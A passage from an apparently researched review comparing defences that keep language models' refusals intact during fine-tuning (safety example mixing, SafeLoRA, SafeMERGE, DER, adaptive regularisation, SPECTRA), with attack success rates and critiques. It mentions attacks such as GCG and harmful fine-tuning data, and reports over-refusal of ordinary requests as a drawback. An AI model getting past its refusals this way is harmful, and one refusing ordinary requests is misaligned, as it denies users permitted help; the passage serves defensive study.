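The safeguards ranked in the same order on the general tests. On DirectHarm4, the average over the nine combinations rose from 11.5% to 23.6% after telecoms training. It was 10.7% with safety examples, 13.4% with SafeLoRA and 9.0% with SafeMERGE. Safety examples lowered accuracy on the telecoms questions by at most 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for SafeLoRA and 0.7 for SafeMERGE.

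The TSpecLLM result is striking because training updated the model's weights only about ten times (five epochs of 64 examples, in batches of 32). This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that most of the damage from benign data comes in the first ten steps.

SafeMERGE did best in every comparison, but never beat adding safety examples by more than 3.6 points. Some of that lead may come from how the researchers ran the test. SafeMERGE is their own method, and they tried a range of settings for both repairs but report results for only one number of safety examples per dataset. SafeMERGE also used 1,000 safety examples of its own, 100 times as many as they mixed into TSpecLLM. They did not test for over-refusal. The rates are a little puzzling, since 22% of 125 requests is 27.5 requests. They may be averages of several runs, but the paper doesn't mention any.

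Djuhera and colleagues also added refusals of harmful telecoms requests, such as how to destroy a base station, and saw no notable gain. General refusals were enough here because TeleHarm's requests are openly harmful. General safety examples helped much less in the context confusion experiments, where the questions were innocent.

The researchers suggest that lists, tables and formulas caused the damage, and claim that format alone is enough to cause it. They did not test the same content in another format, so their results don't establish this.

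They also tested two published telecoms models, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of telecoms text and then on ordinary instructions without safety examples. Both gave unsafe answers about 78% of the time on DirectHarm4. One more epoch of instruction training with 2,500 safety examples lowered this to 15.5% for the Llama model and 13.5% for the Gemma model, slightly above SafeMERGE's rates and well below SafeLoRA's. But this kind of training normally starts from a raw model, and if these models did too, they had few refusals for the telecoms text to remove.

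### Replaying stored safety examples

*Unforgotten Safety* tests six methods from continual learning. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled them, with normal answers. They then fine-tuned it on school maths (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) or Python code. Methods that store safety examples kept a number equal to 5% of the task data. The rates below were measured after fine-tuning on clean task data and are averaged over three lists of harmful requests.

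| Method | How it protects refusals | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Replays safety examples and matches the earlier model's scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a short unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would weaken stored refusals | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
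| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the model's activations on task data near their earlier values | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merges the weights from safety training and task training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Refresh Learning had the lowest rates, but its accuracy on film reviews was 87.3%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers prefer DER for its overall balance. Its accuracy was 94.4% on film reviews and 22.0% on maths, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 24.8%.

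DER does more than put old examples back into the training data. For each stored request x, it also keeps z, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next token. Training then minimises

task penalty + λ × ‖current scores − z‖²

where λ sets how much the second part counts. An ordinary safety example tells the model which token comes next, while DER also tells it how likely the alternatives should be.

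Replay alone therefore can't explain all of DER's result. The fairest comparison would be with the same safety examples mixed in as plain text, but the researchers tried plain mixing only on task data that was 10% openly harmful. There, ordinary fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 76.7% for maths, 78.3% for sentiment and 86.9% for code. Plain mixing cut these to 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2%, while DER cut them to 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%. Plain mixing achieved at least 93% of DER's reduction on every task. SafeLoRA did far worse than either, with rates of 24.4%, 72.4% and 35.5%.

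Learning without Forgetting stores no safety examples, so replay isn't always necessary. On the partly harmful data, its models also refused at most 3% of harmless requests that sounded risky, while DER's refused 9% to 16%. But when 20% of the maths data was harmful, the attack success rate for Learning without Forgetting jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. Learning without Forgetting's results on maths and sentiment are identical for clean data and 10% harmful data, which may be a copying mistake.

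The model in these tests had unusually fragile refusals. Qi and colleagues measured a rate of only 3.3% for Meta's own Llama 2 chat model after fine-tuning on GSM8K, though they used different training settings and only one test list. The researchers who ran these tests also had the original safety data to replay, whereas most companies would need a substitute such as generative replay.

### Holding the model near its original behaviour

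Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, leave the data alone and change how strongly the model learns from each batch. Their method, adaptive regularisation, adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model's next-token probabilities. A risk score s between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

β = 0.1 + 0.8s

total penalty = (1 − β) × task penalty + β × drift penalty

The task gets 90% of the weight when the risk score is 0 and 10% when it is 1, so at a score of 1 the model changes little. The score comes either from a judge model that evaluates the model's answers or from a simple classifier that uses the model's activations just before it answers.

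Adaptive regularisation worked very well on harmful training data, which most of the tests used. After 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples, the attack success rate was about 97% with ordinary training and 2% to 9% with adaptive regularisation. The researchers also trained the models on GSM8K and tested them on HEx-PHI. The fixed method in this table is the penalty from Qi and colleagues, which mainly protects the first few tokens of an answer.

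| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Fixed protection | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

The gains are much smaller here, and for Phi and the larger Qwen most of the damage remained. The classifier looks for harmful intent in the request, and a maths problem has none, so the risk score presumably stayed low and left only a weak pull towards the original model. In three of the five models, adaptive regularisation beat the fixed method by at most one percentage point, or about three answers in 300.

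The maths results also make it hard to judge how much the protection interferes with learning, because four of the five models got worse at maths after training on maths problems. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.6% with ordinary training and to 77.2% with adaptive regularisation. When training makes a model worse at its task, any method that limits the training will look good. A better test would use a task that the model learns successfully.

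The version that reads activations takes no longer to train than ordinary fine-tuning, but it needs about twice the memory because it requires a copy of the original model. Saving the original model's outputs in advance cuts the memory to 1.25 times the usual amount, but the saved outputs take up about 74 GB for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens each. At that length, 10,000 examples would take up roughly 2.5 TB. The judge version takes 17.5% longer to train. Adding 1% safety examples of similar length makes training about 1% longer and needs no second model.

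### Repair without retraining

A company that has already deployed a specialised model may not want to retrain it, or may no longer have the data. For such cases, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPECTRA, a method that edits the model's weights directly.

They first compute a refusal direction r in the original chat model, by subtracting its average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. They then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to find W̃, the part of a weight matrix W that is most active on them. The edited matrix is

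W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

The edit adds a multiple of r to the layer's output, equal to α times the active part's value along r. If α is 0.015, the edit would add 0.6r for a harmful request with a value of 40 along r, and 0.03r for a harmless request with a value of 2.

The original model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's. In a simpler version of the edit on a medical Llama 2 model, the original model's direction cut the success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that gets past refusals, from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's direction cut it only to 25%.

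The researchers then repaired five published models. They tested each on harmful requests from its field, using an existing list of medical requests and new lists of 201 legal and 142 financial requests.

| Model | Harmful requests in its field, before → after | Automated attack (GCG), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
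| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

For Llama 2 in finance, the improvement within the field amounts to two answers. Gemma 2 in finance improved much more, but it was the only one of the five models that had been answering many plain harmful requests. It answered 21% of them before the repair and 0% afterwards. The three Llama models already refused all 100 of these requests, so for them "restoring" general safety means better resistance to jailbreaks. The main results also leave out the original chat models, so they don't show how much of the lost safety the repair recovered.

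SPECTRA changed the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca requests by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. SafeMERGE raised it by 15 points on average, a serious drawback that the telecoms study could not have detected. However, this comparison comes from SPECTRA's developers, and ordinary requests test over-refusal less severely than XSTest does. Knowledge scores fell by at most 5 points. SPECTRA needs separate settings for each model, and Chhabra and colleagues did not compare it with adding safety examples.

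### Attempts at common tests

Results for a method called Lisa show why separate studies are hard to combine. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on task data, and limits how far the weights move in each phase. In *Unforgotten Safety*, the attack success rate with Lisa was 0% after training on clean maths data. When Goel and colleagues tested Lisa on entirely harmful data, the rate was between 63% and 69%.

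Hossain and colleagues built SafeTuneBed to put such methods through the same tests. Of the 24 recent defences they looked at, more than 60% had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other defence had used. Their toolkit has seven training datasets, including GSM8K, Alpaca and Dolly, each in a clean version and in versions with 5% and 30% harmful data. Researchers can run their own methods on all of them.

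A demonstration on Llama 2 7B Chat compared plain LoRA, which has no defence, with Lisa and with Vaccine, which strengthens a model during its original safety training. On clean data, Lisa did worse than no defence. The attack success rate reached 39% with Lisa but stayed between 12% and 25% with plain LoRA and Vaccine. Lisa did best when 30% of the data was harmful, so a developer with clean data could easily pick the wrong method from tests on harmful data.

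The toolkit detects refusals by keyword, which may penalise Lisa for safe answers that don't refuse. This is unlikely to fully explain Lisa's poor results, because a judge model also gave its answers worse harmfulness scores. The demonstration doesn't include plain mixing of safety examples.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Task data | Weights or training code | Safety data | Extra computing |
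|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Yes | Usually the weights of the model or a similar one | Usually some harmful and safe reference examples | From half an hour to many hours for 10,000 examples |
| Adding safety examples | Yes | No | Yes, often 1% or more of the task data | In proportion to the added text |
| DER | Yes | Both | Yes, 5% in the main tests | Replay, plus storage for the earlier scores |
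| Learning without Forgetting | Yes | Both | No | The earlier model's activations on the task data |
| Adaptive regularisation | Yes | Both | Labelled prompts or a judge model | Up to 17.5% more time and about twice the memory |
| SafeLoRA | No | Weights of the raw, chat and tuned models | Only to choose the threshold | No training |
| SafeMERGE | No | Weights of the raw, chat and tuned models | Yes, 1,000 examples in the telecoms tests | One short training run |
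| SPECTRA | No | Weights of the chat and tuned models | General harmful and harmless prompts | No training, but a search for settings |

Adding safety examples is the only approach in the table that a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can use without help from the provider or an open model.

Some of these methods already combine safeguards. DER combines replay with a change in the training penalty, and SafeMERGE combines safety examples with a repair of the weights. But none of the five studies compares screening with a change to the training method or a repair, or combines it with either. They also don't test safety examples chosen with DataRx, which might close the small gap between plain mixing and SafeMERGE.

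All five measure success mainly by how models respond to harmful requests, so their results don't show which approach works best against context confusion or against emergent misalignment, where adding good answers has had mixed results. A penalty for drifting from the original model could in principle limit both problems, since it applies to behaviour in general, not just refusals. But the risk score in adaptive regularisation would probably stay low on innocent questions about wildlife recordings or car repairs, as it presumably did on maths problems.
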